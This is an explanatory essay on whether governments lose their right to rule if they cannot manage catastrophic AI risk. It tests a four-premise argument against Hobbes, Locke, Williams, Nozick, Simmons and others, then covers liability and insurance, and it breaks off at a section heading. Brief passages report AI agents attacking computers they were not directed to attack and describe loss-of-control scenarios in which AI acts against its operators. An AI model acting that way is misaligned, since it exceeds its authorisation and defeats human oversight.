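# Can a Government Be Legitimate If It Cannot Manage Catastrophic Risk from AI?

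## The argument and its terms

Political philosophers have long asked what gives a government the right to make laws and force people to obey them. One old answer, put most starkly by the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, is that a ruler who keeps people safe has a claim on their obedience. Artificial intelligence is a new and difficult case for this answer. Some of the people who build AI systems, and many who study them, think these systems could kill very large numbers of people or permanently take control from humans. If they are right, and governments can do little about it, then a government that bases its claim to rule on protecting people seems to be in trouble. Whether its right to rule would be weaker, disappear entirely, or remain unaffected is an open question.

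Warnings about AI are not new, but in 2026 there were also incidents to point to. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They thought they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, and they feared that capabilities would then outrun anyone's understanding. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible but, Fortune (2026) reported, did not yet ask any company to slow down. In September, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress across the industry, with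 government help where competing companies cannot lawfully coordinate. The same month a group of American state legislators wrote, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), that the question of how to protect the public had become "even more urgent".

Hu and Sobel, a philosopher and a law professor, complain in *Demystifying the AI Discourse* (2026) that the public hears speculative claims of incalculable risks and incomprehensible benefits, often from the same people. They point to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company told investors that it tries to reduce catastrophic risks to society but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". They do not deny that there are serious threats, but they worry that such talk leaves people unable to think about them. A claim about anyone's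 right to rule should not rest on how people feel about AI, which is one reason to take the argument in steps.

### Four premises, two conclusions

The argument has four premises:

1. Protecting people from grave threats that they cannot handle alone is a core purpose of government.
2. Tail risks are among those threats. A tail risk is a possible outcome that is very unlikely in any one year but whose harm would be extreme.
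3. A government that cannot serve a core purpose loses some or all of its legitimacy, that is, its moral right to rule.
4. Present governments cannot manage AI catastrophe.

If all four premises are true, and if AI catastrophe is a threat of the kind that premises 1 and 2 describe, then present governments have lost some or all of their legitimacy. Some people who accept this conclude that the state must take control of dangerous AI from private companies so that it can do its job again. Others conclude that authority must pass from the state to whoever can manage the risk.

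This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published it whole, and its parts appear separately, often in the work of people who would reject the rest. The first premise is the easiest to find. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration signed by former presidents and prime ministers, AI scientists and Nobel laureates, states near the top that "a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens." But the signatories deny the fourth premise. They say that governments have the power to change things and that it is misleading to claim technology moves too quickly for regulation.

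The second premise has academic support. The legal scholar Noam Kolt holds that policymakers have a responsibility for large, longer-term risks from AI as well as for present harms such as biased lending software, and he thinks market forces are unlikely to deal with the large risks. The philosophers Shulman and Thornley reach a related conclusion using standard cost-benefit analysis, the method governments already use to compare policies. They find that it implies much more spending on preventing catastrophe, even without the controversial view that the far future should dominate present decisions. However, both claims are about what governments should do, not what a government forfeits by failing to do it.

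The AI debate mostly leaves that claim, the third premise, unstated. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) come closest to stating it in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak, and ask how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do) would affect the balance. It could produce a "despotic Leviathan" through surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state whose legitimacy erodes relative to private actors who have the technology. This reads most naturally as a forecast that states that fall behind will lose standing. Premise 3 is the moral claim that they will *deserve* to lose it, which a forecast cannot establish.

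Premise 4 has many advocates. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) likened political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. A writer in The Progressive (2026) criticized both the government and the companies more harshly, writing that officials had retreated and that in 2025 twelve frontier companies (those that build the most capable models) had published their own safety frameworks with no public input or democratic mandate.

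"Cannot" could mean that a government lacks either the ability or the will, though. The journalist David Sirota (2026) accuses technology leaders of asking everyone to presume that democracies can't restrain AI and must therefore defer to them. He answers that guardrails are possible, because liability laws have limited risks before, but that the industry has bought enough politicians to block them. On his account, the government lacks the will. It is not obvious whether this is better or worse for its legitimacy, though we usually blame people more for failing to do what they could have done.

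The premise helps the argument only if "managing" a risk means something like reducing it to a level that people could reasonably be asked to live with, while imposing only burdens they could reasonably be asked to bear. If it meant reducing the risk to zero, no government would manage any serious risk, and neither would any replacement.

The two conclusions also come in several strengths. Amodei proposes a mild form of the first, modeled on the American aviation regulator. Frontier models would have to pass tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of those that fail. Private companies would still build the models. A much stronger form is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, one of the calls to action that Hu and Sobel collect. It would create a federal agency to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human)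 and pause advanced development. A contributor to UnHerd (2026) thinks prevention is futile and wants the authorities to protect power grids, airports and other critical infrastructure instead. This would be a way for the state to protect people without controlling AI.

The second conclusion appears more often as a prediction or hint than as a demand. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a default future in which AI causes slow governments to fragment or shrink to a few core competencies. Chamlee-Wright and Matzko (2026), in *Governance Beyond State Capacity*, note that Google's Android system sent a warning to 11.4 million phones two minutes before an earthquake struck Venezuela in June 2026. For decades, such warnings had come almost exclusively from governments. They conclude that private provision deserves a place beside the state's, but they do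 not argue that the state should hand over its authority. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, resists even small moves in this direction on AI. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei, who is proposing the plan, runs the company that is winning the race.

Neither conclusion follows from the four premises alone. The first also requires that control over AI would enable the state to manage the risk, and that this control would not create dangers as bad as the one it removes. The second also requires that somebody else can manage the risk, and that being able to manage it confers a right to rule. This last assumption looks doubtful. A doctor who is the only person able to stop an epidemic in a town has a strong claim to be listened to, and perhaps to be obeyed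 about quarantine, but that does not give her a right to govern the town.

The two camps also disagree about how long the incapacity in premise 4 will last. Those who want the state to take control must think it can be cured, while those who want authority to move elsewhere must think it can't be, or not in time.

### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Much of the confusion around this argument comes from conflating related ideas, such as legitimacy and public acceptance. In this report, *legitimacy* means a government's moral right to rule, and *public acceptance* means people's belief that it has that right. A government can have either without the other. A skilful propagandist may be widely accepted with no right to rule, and half the country may regard a legitimate government as a usurper. When commentators say that governments lose legitimacy by failing to protect people, they often mean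 that governments lose acceptance. An opinion poll can't settle whether a government is legitimate, because it measures only what people believe.

*Political obligation* is a citizen's moral duty to obey the law because it is the law. An example is the duty to obey a speed limit on an empty road at night, where nobody is in danger and the only reason to slow down is that a legitimate authority has set the limit. The duty not to murder is different, because everyone has it with or without a statute. If premise 3 is right and a government has lost all its legitimacy, its citizens no longer have political obligations, but they still have a duty not to murder.

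*State capacity* is a government's practical ability to learn what is happening, decide what to do and enforce its decisions. With AI, each of these can fail separately. Officials may not know what a company's newest model can do. They may know but take three years to agree on a rule. They may have a rule but no way to apply it to a model running on servers abroad. Premise 4 is a claim about capacity, and premise 3 is needed to draw a conclusion about legitimacy from it.

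The last of these ideas, *justification*, makes that step harder than it looks. The American philosopher A. John Simmons distinguished it from legitimacy. To justify a state is to show that people are better off with it than without it. Whether the state has a right to rule a given person is a separate question, and on Simmons's view the answer depends on what has passed between that person and the state, above all on whether she has consented. A state can therefore be worth having without having a right to rule her, just as even the best hospital in a region has no right to operate on someone who hasn't agreed to the operation.

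Protection seems to bear first on a state's justification, because a state that protects nobody is less worth having. It takes a further argument to show that such a state also loses a right to rule that it gained in some other way, such as by consent. The same distinction applies equally to any body that hopes to replace the state. That body might protect people very well, and so be well worth having, but still have no right to give anyone orders.

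Not all philosophers share Simmons's emphasis on actual consent. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff test AI governance against five classic social contract theorists, from Hobbes to Robert Nozick. They divide legitimacy into procedural, moral-substantive and recognitional forms, and they allow consent to be explicit, tacit or hypothetical. The four-premise argument relies on the moral-substantive form, since its premises concern what a government achieves for people and don't mention how it came to power. The argument also fits best with hypothetical consent, the agreement that reasonable people *would* give if asked. Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to be governed on condition of protection from AI, but reasonable people would quite plausibly insist on that condition.

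### The kinds of AI catastrophe

*AI catastrophe* here means mass death or lasting loss of human control caused by the misuse, malfunction or independent action of AI systems. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts the commonly discussed risks into six types. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where a capable model lets a malicious person do something more efficiently than he could have without it. The second is cyberattack, for example on power and water systems. The next two are sudden loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it, and gradual loss of control, when people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. The last two, environmental and geopolitical risks, fit the definition only where the damage ends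 in mass death or lasting loss of control. Companies' own safety tests concentrate on weapons, cyberattack and sudden loss of control. This definition excludes some very bad events. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would count as a catastrophe here only if many people died or nobody could ever regain control.

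### Two hazards with the same expected toll

Tail risks are hard to assess with ordinary political judgement. Suppose a country faces two hazards. Hazard A kills 1,000 people every year. Hazard B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and otherwise kills no one. Both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, because 10 million divided by 10,000 is 1,000. A government that cared only about expected deaths would pay the same amount to remove either hazard.

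The two hazards would look very different to the public. Over 30 years, hazard A kills 30,000 people, with funerals and public inquiries. Hazard B has a 0.9999 chance of not occurring in any given year, so the chance that it doesn't occur in 30 years is 0.9999^30, or 99.7%. An adult would almost certainly never see it during a whole career, and would have to wait nearly 7,000 years for an even chance of seeing it once.

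The absence of a disaster from B is also very weak evidence about its risk. Suppose the experts were wrong and the true chance of B is 1 in 1,000 a year, making it ten times as dangerous as hazard A. There would still be a 97% chance of thirty years without a disaster. Thirty quiet years are therefore only about 1.03 times as probable under the experts' lower estimate as under the higher one, so the fact that "it has never happened here" is almost no evidence for choosing between them.

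Hazard B is a simple case because its odds are given, and nobody can give odds for AI with the same confidence. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by an Australian minister, places such risks under Knightian uncertainty, which means that their probabilities cannot be calculated from past cases as an insurer would calculate them. The minister does not think this is a reason to stop weighing costs and benefits, and that seems right, but it does make any single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe deserve suspicion.

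AI catastrophe may not be a tail risk. The same lecture cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of human extinction from all causes at one in six over the coming century. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1 in 550 a year, and 30 years would pass without extinction about 95% of the time. But the risk from AI may be concentrated in the next decade. One of the warnings that Hu and Sobel trace to Anthropic is of a more than 10% risk that AI could kill all humans. Anyone who believes a number like that about the near future hardly needs premise 2, since a one in ten chance of extinction would be a grave threat on any view. The premise matters for people who think the risk is much smaller and wonder whether a government owes its citizens anything because of it.

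They will learn little from watching how governments fare. Kolt observes that people, including lawmakers, systematically overlook rare events with huge consequences, and that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. If two governments face hazard B, and one spends heavily to remove it while the other ignores it, they will almost certainly have the same record after 30 years. The government that did nothing will have had lower taxes, so public acceptance may well favour it.

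## Protection as the purpose of government

Almost nobody denies that governments should protect people, but premise 1 could mean either that protection is one of a government's purposes or that a government gets its right to rule by protecting people. A lifeguard's purpose is to save swimmers, but she has her job because the town hired her. If she can't swim, the town has good reason to dismiss her. Similarly, protection could be a purpose of government, and a condition of keeping the right to rule, without being the source of that right.

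Two imaginary countries help to separate these possibilities. The first is an island that a general seizes without the inhabitants' consent and then rules very well. Burglary almost disappears, his government keeps epidemics out, and the sea walls hold. The second is a mainland republic whose adult citizens have all freely signed its constitution and vote in fair elections. But its police rarely come when people call, and its sea walls fail when the sea rises. Philosophers who agree that protection matters disagree sharply about which government has a right to rule.

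### Hobbes and the power to protect

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagined people living without government. They are roughly equal, in the sense that the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. Being equal, they all have some hope of getting what they want, and when two of them want the same thing they become enemies. Hobbes thought they would fight for gain, safety and reputation. The desire for safety leads even peaceful people to fight. A farmer who can't tell whether his neighbour means to attack may decide that his best defence is to attack first, and the neighbour can reason the same way about him.

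War in this sense doesn't require constant fighting. Hobbes compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Because people can't count on peace, they don't plant, build or sail, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes asked readers who found this view of human nature too dark why they locked their doors at night when they had laws and officers to protect them.

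Hobbes's comparison of war to weather helps in applying his argument to rare disasters, since he counted a standing danger as an evil even on days when nothing happens. But it helps only so far, because the danger he described was known to everyone and changed how everyone lived, while a hazard that farmers never think about doesn't stop them from planting.

People can reason their way out of this condition. Each sees that he should seek peace where he can get it, and give up his freedom to defend himself however he likes, provided that others do the same. But promises alone won't hold, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes concluded that people need a permanent common power, after rejecting three less drastic solutions. A small group is unsafe because a few extra enemies can tip the balance against it. Members of a large crowd will get in each other's way if each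 follows his own judgement. An alliance formed for a single war will fall apart once the common enemy has gone. People create the common power by agreeing with one another that each will authorise a ruler to act for him, on condition that the others do so too.

The subjects make this agreement with one another, not with the sovereign, so he has made them no promise that he could break. Hobbes concluded that no subject can escape his duty to obey by claiming that the sovereign has forfeited power. He also argued that if some subjects say the sovereign has broken the terms and others deny it, there is no judge above them to decide, and they return to fighting.

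Chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, limits the duty to obey. Subjects are obliged to the sovereign only as long as he has the power to protect them. Nobody can give up by agreement the right to defend himself when no one else will, so the agreement to obey never covered that situation. "The end of obedience is protection", Hobbes wrote, and people direct their obedience to wherever they see protection, whether in their own sword or someone else's. For example, if a defeated monarch submits to a conqueror, his subjects owe their obedience to the conqueror instead.

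A Hobbesian ruler can lose the right to rule through weakness but not through wickedness. Hobbes therefore gives the argument about AI its strongest classical support, since premise 4 is a claim about weakness. He also comes closest to the conclusion that authority should pass to whoever can manage the danger. He would have accepted the general, because he considered governments founded by conquest legitimate as long as the conquered accepted the victor's terms in exchange for their lives and liberty. He would not have considered the republic legitimate, despite its signatures, if it really couldn't protect the people who signed.

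Hobbes did not say how weak a government must be before its subjects may stop obeying it. He did write that the number of people needed for security depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear", which suggests a standard that rises with the danger. But his examples in chapter 21 are of rulers who have fallen into an enemy's hands, given up power or lost control of the subject altogether. A government that keeps murder rare and runs working courts, but could not stop an engineered pandemic, still keeps its subjects out of the war of all against all. A subject who stopped obeying it would lose the protection she has and gain none against the pandemic. Hobbes would probably have told her to keep obeying and to protect herself against the pandemic as best she could.

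Hobbes also supplies an argument for the other conclusion, that the state should take control. If a sovereign grants subjects a liberty that leaves him unable to provide for their safety, the grant is void unless he openly gives up sovereignty. In chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, Hobbes described the ruler's job as securing "the safety of the people", by which he meant a contented life as well as bare survival, and he held that a ruler who gives away the means of doing this job has deserted it. On this reasoning, a state could not bind itself to leave a dangerous industry alone. But the same reasoning led Hobbes to let the sovereign decide which books people may publish, since opinions can cause wars. A ruler who may do whatever protection requires, and who is the only judge of what it requires, has no limits that a subject could cite. Hobbes accepted this, and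 thought the ruler was accountable only to God for the people's safety.

### Locke's trust

John Locke described a less frightening state of nature and a much more accountable government. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), people without a state already have rights and a moral law that any reasonable person can understand, but they lack a settled law that they all accept, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out a just sentence. Everyone is judge in his own case, so people punish too harshly when they are the victims and do too little when somebody else is. They set up a government to repair these defects and so preserve their "lives, liberties and estates", which Locke collectively called "property".

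Locke thought no rational person would enter into government in order to be worse off, so people can't have agreed to a power that may destroy what they set it up to protect. He therefore treated political power as a trust that rulers hold for the benefit of others. Rulers who use this power to enslave the people or seize their property put themselves at war with the people, and in chapter 19 of the *Second Treatise of Government* he wrote that "by this breach of trust they forfeit the power". The power then returns to the people, who may set up a new legislature as they think best.

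This differs from Hobbes's view, in which people owe obedience to the strongest protector. Suppose a company could manage AI far better than any government. For Locke, its skill might be an excellent reason for people to give it some authority, but it would have none until they did.

It is less clear whether bad protection is a breach of trust. Most of Locke's examples are rulers who attack their people or subvert their laws, rather than rulers who fail to protect them. He expected people to put up with "great mistakes", bad laws and "all the slips of human frailty", and to rebel only after a long series of abuses had made the rulers' intentions plain. But he also wrote that an executive who abandons his job, leaving the laws unenforced, dissolves the government just as a tyrant does. He listed fear and folly, alongside ambition and corruption, among the motives that might lead legislators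 to give somebody absolute power over people's lives. A legislature that foolishly gave a company that kind of power would therefore breach its trust even if it meant well.

Locke also thought that people may act before it is too late. He considered it mockery to tell them to wait until they are in chains and then take care of their liberty. Someone worried about AI could say much the same about waiting for the first catastrophe. But Locke reassured his critics that people don't rise up until the harm is general or they have "manifest evidence" of where things are heading. A tail risk may produce neither general harm nor such evidence until the catastrophe happens, so his permission to act early is hard to use when acting early matters most.

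Locke would have rejected the general's rule, no matter how safe the island was, because nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. He would have wanted to know why the republic's sea walls gave way. If the ministers misjudged the tides, they made a great mistake, and the voters can vote them out. If they had stopped carrying out the laws altogether, there would no longer be a government to obey.

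### Williams: order first, then a reason

Three centuries after Hobbes, the British philosopher Bernard Williams began from the same starting point but came to a different conclusion. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) describes the first political question as that of securing "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation". It comes first because people can't solve, or even pose, any other political question until they have solved it. They need an answer all the time, and what counts as one changes with historical circumstances. This suggests that a new technology could reopen the question, though Williams wasn't thinking about technology here.

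A state that doesn't solve the first question can't be legitimate, but solving it isn't enough. Terror can also produce order, and people wanted a state in order to escape terror, so Williams says the solution must not become part of the problem. He adds the Basic Legitimation Demand, which requires a state to offer each person it claims to rule a justification of its power, and being stronger than them doesn't count as one.

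Williams tried to derive this demand from what rulers themselves claim, not from a moral principle outside politics. If one group simply overpowers another, the two are openly at war. The ancient Spartans regarded the Helots, the people they had enslaved, as enemies, and at one period their officials renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. But rulers who say their subjects would be *wrong* to fight back are claiming more than strength, so they owe the subjects a reason. Nearly every state makes this claim. If people accept a state's justification only because the state has drilled them into it, their acceptance doesn't count.

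Williams's account directly addresses a state's failure to protect its subjects. He imagined a group with virtually no protection from officials or from other subjects. They are no better off than enemies of the state, and nothing can be said to them to explain why they shouldn't revolt. He wrote that even "mere incompetence" in protecting such a group is an objection to the state. The AI argument rests on the same idea, which applies even if the state has no bad intention.

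Williams's point about the Helots fits AI catastrophe imperfectly. He was describing people who are much worse protected than their fellow subjects, while a disaster that could kill anyone leaves nobody worse protected than anybody else. An official could truthfully tell each citizen that the state is doing no more for others than for her. The failure to protect her would still count against the state's answer to the first question, but her complaint would be different from the Helots'. Williams's definition of what people can fear is more helpful to the argument. It covers whatever someone would reasonably be afraid of *if it were likely* to happen to her, including suffering and death, so a way of dying still counts even if it is improbable. He didn't say how improbable it has to be before a state may ignore it.

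Critics say Williams relies on unacknowledged moral claims, assumes a dubious picture of politics as consensus, and has too moralised an idea of what it is to rule. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall 2015) defends him against all three charges. The dispute makes little difference to premise 1. Even if the critics are right and the demand is an ordinary moral principle, order is still necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient.

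The general might therefore pass Williams's test for legitimacy. He must justify his rule to every islander by more than the fact that he won, and in some periods of history it might have been enough to explain how each of them benefits. Williams believed that some non-liberal states have been legitimate, though he thought such states generally fail the test in the modern world. The republic can show its citizens their signatures, but it must also answer the first question, and it doesn't currently have a good answer.

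### What a strict libertarian keeps

Premise 1 can also appeal to people who want government to do very little. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, is among the best-known defences of such a government. His minimal state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and enforces their contracts. Nozick held that no state that does more than this can be justified.

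*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) explains how Nozick defended the minimal state against the anarchist claim that every state must violate somebody's rights. Nozick described how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. People in a state of nature hire agencies to protect them, one agency comes to dominate the territory, and it eventually protects everybody there, though nobody planned to create a state. If this is possible, the anarchist is wrong to say that states necessarily do wrong, and if it would happen naturally, people have reason to prefer a minimal state to anarchy.

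Nozick strips a government of its schools, pensions and arts grants and leaves only protection, which is good support for the claim that protection is the purpose of government. But he doesn't support the claim that protecting people gives a government the right to rule them, because he looked for that right in the actual history between a state and its subjects. As Simmons reads him, a state has a special claim to enforce justice when enough residents have agreed to let it. Somebody who imposed a minimal state by force would have no better right to enforce justice than a group of the state's subjects, even if he protected them all. So the general has no special right to rule. The republic has plenty of willing clients, and bad service gives them an excellent reason to withdraw their agreement but doesn't by itself cancel it.

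Nozick's minimal state protects people from wrongs that other people do to them. An asteroid strike is not such a wrong, so he would need a further argument to justify taxing anyone to prevent one. Stopping a terrorist who builds a weapon with an AI model's help is clearly part of the state's purpose. Careless companies are a harder case because Nozick had trouble deciding when merely exposing someone to a risk violates her rights.

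### Where the right to rule might come from instead

Simmons makes consent even more important than Nozick did. He defines a state's legitimacy as an exclusive right to impose binding duties on its subjects, along with rights to their compliance and to use force if they don't comply. Since he thinks a state gets these rights from its dealings with each person, it can be legitimate towards one resident and illegitimate towards her neighbour. The general may be doing the islanders a great deal of good, but he has the right to rule only those who have consented to his rule.

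Consent alone doesn't quite establish the republic's legitimacy. It has to be free and informed, and Simmons reads Locke as adding that people can't bind themselves to an immoral arrangement, or to a state that is a worse bargain than having no state at all. Protection is therefore still a condition on the contract, though not a demanding one. The republic's citizens presumably still have courts, roads and some police, and they would have to be in very great danger before they would be better off with no government. A government's failure to control AI would make it a worse bargain than anarchy only if anarchy handled AI better, which is hard to believe.

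Consent theory also has an odd consequence for the four-premise argument, since AI can't take away a right to rule that a government never had. Simmons observes that almost none of us chose to live in a state, so on his view most governments have no right to rule most of the people they govern. But he presents his approach as the minority one. He complains that philosophers today typically use the same arguments to show that a state is worth having and that it has a right to rule. Anyone who reasons that way will find it much easier to believe that a government loses its right to rule when it stops being worth having.

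Other philosophers base legitimacy on democratic procedure. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the fact that citizens disagree about justice but have to live under common laws. He argues that voting settles their disagreements in a way that everyone can see treats them as equals. A citizen who ignores a fair democratic decision because she thinks she knows better puts her judgement above everyone else's. But a majority that takes away some people's votes or basic liberties destroys the equality that gave its decisions authority. The republic has this kind of authority, which the general never had, and it doesn't obviously lose any by being bad at building sea walls.

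David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives competence a role in justifying authority, but warns against inferring that whoever knows best should be in charge. An expert may be right about what people ought to do and still have no right to make them do it, so understanding AI best wouldn't entitle a company to rule. Estlund doesn't think a fair procedure is enough either, because tossing a coin is fair. He thinks democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to make better decisions than chance would, above all in avoiding great evils such as war, famine and epidemics.

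For Estlund, then, the republic could lose some of its claim to legitimacy if its elections kept producing governments that were no better than chance at keeping people alive. One collapsed wall wouldn't show that, because a procedure that is usually right will sometimes be wrong. And if a hazard strikes only once in thousands of years, we have hardly any record by which to judge the procedure.

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that all these theories fail and that no state has any authority. In *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, Huemer (2025) asks why governments may do things that we would call extortion or kidnapping if anyone else did them. Nobody signed a social contract, he points out, and living in a country counts as agreeing to its rules only if the state already has the right to make people obey or leave. He argues that voting doesn't give the state authority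 either. If three people in a group of five vote to take the other two's money, they are still stealing it, even though everyone had an equal vote. That example assumes that everybody already knows whose money it is. One reader objected in the comments that property rules may not exist without a state to uphold them, in which case Huemer can't use them to show that the state has no authority.

Huemer accepts that the need for protection can justify some coercion. In his example, a lifeboat is taking on water and too few passengers are willing to bail. He agrees that someone with a gun may force the rest to help, but she may not go on to redistribute their money or tell them what to eat. She also has no special standing, because anyone on the boat could have done the same. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2013), he used the same reasoning against Hobbes. He argued that even if life without a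 state would be a war of all against all, that justifies only the least coercion that will prevent the war. This might include laws against violence and courts to settle disputes, but not farm subsidies or rockets to Mars.

Econlib quotes a passage from Huemer's book in which the right to coerce also depends on "having a correct (or at least well-justified) plan for saving the boat". By this standard, if shutting down a laboratory by force were the only way to prevent an AI catastrophe, the government could do it, and so in principle could anybody else. But a government with no credible plan could not use the danger to justify its orders. The general may enforce his quarantine if it works and nothing gentler would, but he can't claim any wider right to rule. The republic is an unusual case for Huemer because its citizens did sign a contract, and he accepts genuine contracts. They would presumably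 be like customers of a firm, and could complain of poor service in the same way.

A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* (2013) thought that the leaking boat example made authority look less necessary than it is. Anyone can see that a leaking boat needs bailing and can start without orders. But if the boat is sound, nobody can swim, and the passengers have to row to land, they won't get there by each just rowing as hard as she can. They have to coordinate, and that usually means following someone's directions.

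AI seems more like the rowing boat, because developers and inspectors need to agree on which models count as dangerous, how long to test them and who checks the results. Several answers might work, but they have to settle on one. That gives people a reason to follow a common rule even when they would have chosen a slightly different one, which is more than Huemer allows. In the 1980s, Joseph Raz built a general theory of authority on a related idea, that people can do better by following directives than by relying on their own judgement. Still, authority to coordinate a shared task doesn't extend to the rest of people's lives.

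### A condition with several heights

The claim that the purpose of government is protection holds up almost entirely. Even Huemer, who would like to see whether competing private agencies could replace the police and the courts, assumes that people will need protection and will pay someone to provide it. He doubts that the provider has to be a government.

The claim that protection confers the right to rule has much less support. Hobbes comes close to it, but even he required some kind of submission from the people being protected. The others hold, to very different degrees, that protecting people badly counts against a government, but not that protecting them well makes anyone a ruler. This is a problem for people who want authority to go to whoever can manage AI, because their view depends on success earning a right to rule. These philosophers usually offer them, at most, a reason for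 the public to consider giving authority to someone new.

They also differ in how demanding they make the condition. Simmons sets it about as low as it can go, requiring only that a state be better than no state at all, so a government that can do nothing about AI may easily meet it. Williams's condition depends on what a state is able to do. He noted that liberals ask more of a state because they expect it to be able to do more, so a government that could reduce a danger but doesn't try is in a worse position than one that never had the means. Hobbes would have judged the two the other way round, because he cared about whether the ruler had the power to protect and thought subjects had no standing to complain about how the ruler used it. Locke is closer to Williams, since he forgave mistakes but not abandonment.

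The answer depends a good deal on what "cannot" means in premise 4. If governments lack the power to manage AI catastrophe, that threatens their right to rule on Hobbes's view, though Locke would probably excuse them. If they have the power but companies have persuaded them not to use it, Locke's charge of a broken trust begins to apply, while Hobbes would tell their subjects to keep obeying.

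## Why low-probability catastrophes fall to government

A government's duty to protect people need not cover every danger. People can lock their own doors, choose not to build on a flood plain, and buy insurance against much of the rest. But according to Premise 2, people can't handle tail risks alone, including dangers like hazard B that almost certainly won't strike in anyone's lifetime. That needs an argument, because insurers are in the business of covering unlikely losses, and a company that builds something dangerous has its own reasons not to cause a disaster.

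### What markets leave undone

Protection from a catastrophe is often a *public good*, which means that people benefit whether or not they pay for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Shulman and Thornley cite a plan for a network that would monitor American waterways and wastewater for dangerous new pathogens. It would cost $10.4 billion a year to run, or about $32 per American. Many people would probably consider that a bargain, but those who didn't pay would get the same protection as those who did, so a company selling subscriptions would have few customers.

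AI companies face the same problem with safety research, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. A company that pays for the research bears the whole cost, while its competitors get much of the benefit. They also share a reputation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 helped turn the public against the whole nuclear industry, and an AI accident could do the same to AI companies, so each of them would like the others to be careful. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and has an interest in the subject, though he did the research before he joined.)

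Harm to outsiders is a bigger problem. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 trillion of harm, which is most of what the world economy produces in a year, the expected harm is $100 billion a year. But the courts can't take more than the $1 trillion the company has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. It bears 1% of the risk it creates, and everyone else bears the rest.

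Suppose the company's engineers propose a safety measure that would halve the risk for $5 billion a year. It would spare the world $50 billion a year in expected harm, but it would save the company only $500 million, so a board that thought only about its shareholders would turn it down. Higher damages wouldn't change the board's mind, because the company would lose the same $1 trillion even if a court awarded ten times as much.

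Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, so liability beyond its assets doesn't deter it. The same company would bear half the cost of a $2 trillion disaster and the full cost of a $500 billion one. Liability law therefore works worst for the largest disasters. Sirota is right that liability law has limited risks before, but mostly risks of harm that somebody could afford to pay for.

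The example ignores that real executives also care about staying alive and not killing people. But each of them has only one life to lose, and a great deal to gain from getting ahead of competitors. Trout adds that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. If that company sets the pace, caution at the average company doesn't help much.

The obvious remedy is compulsory insurance, which most countries use to cover drivers who couldn't pay for a crash. It works for drivers because they mostly crash separately. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year, expects to pay $1 million and will nearly always pay between $800,000 and $1.2 million. If the 10,000 losses instead come all together or not at all, the insurer still expects to pay $1 million a year, but on average it pays nothing in 99 years out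 of 100 and $100 million in the remaining year. Because that year could be the first, the insurer would need to start with a century of premiums in reserve.

An AI catastrophe would cause correlated losses of this kind, and Trout concedes that pooling does little for them. He still wants insurers involved, because having their own money at stake gives them a reason to inspect customers and insist on safeguards. But he says even OpenAI and Anthropic can't currently buy enough cover for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over much smaller harms. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature.

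Investors could absorb some losses that insurers can't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Each AI developer would pay a surcharge based on an independent rating of its safety practices, which could give companies a reason to be careful. But a judgment-proof company gains little by insuring against damage it would never have to pay for, so somebody would have to force it to take part.

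### The insurer behind the insurers

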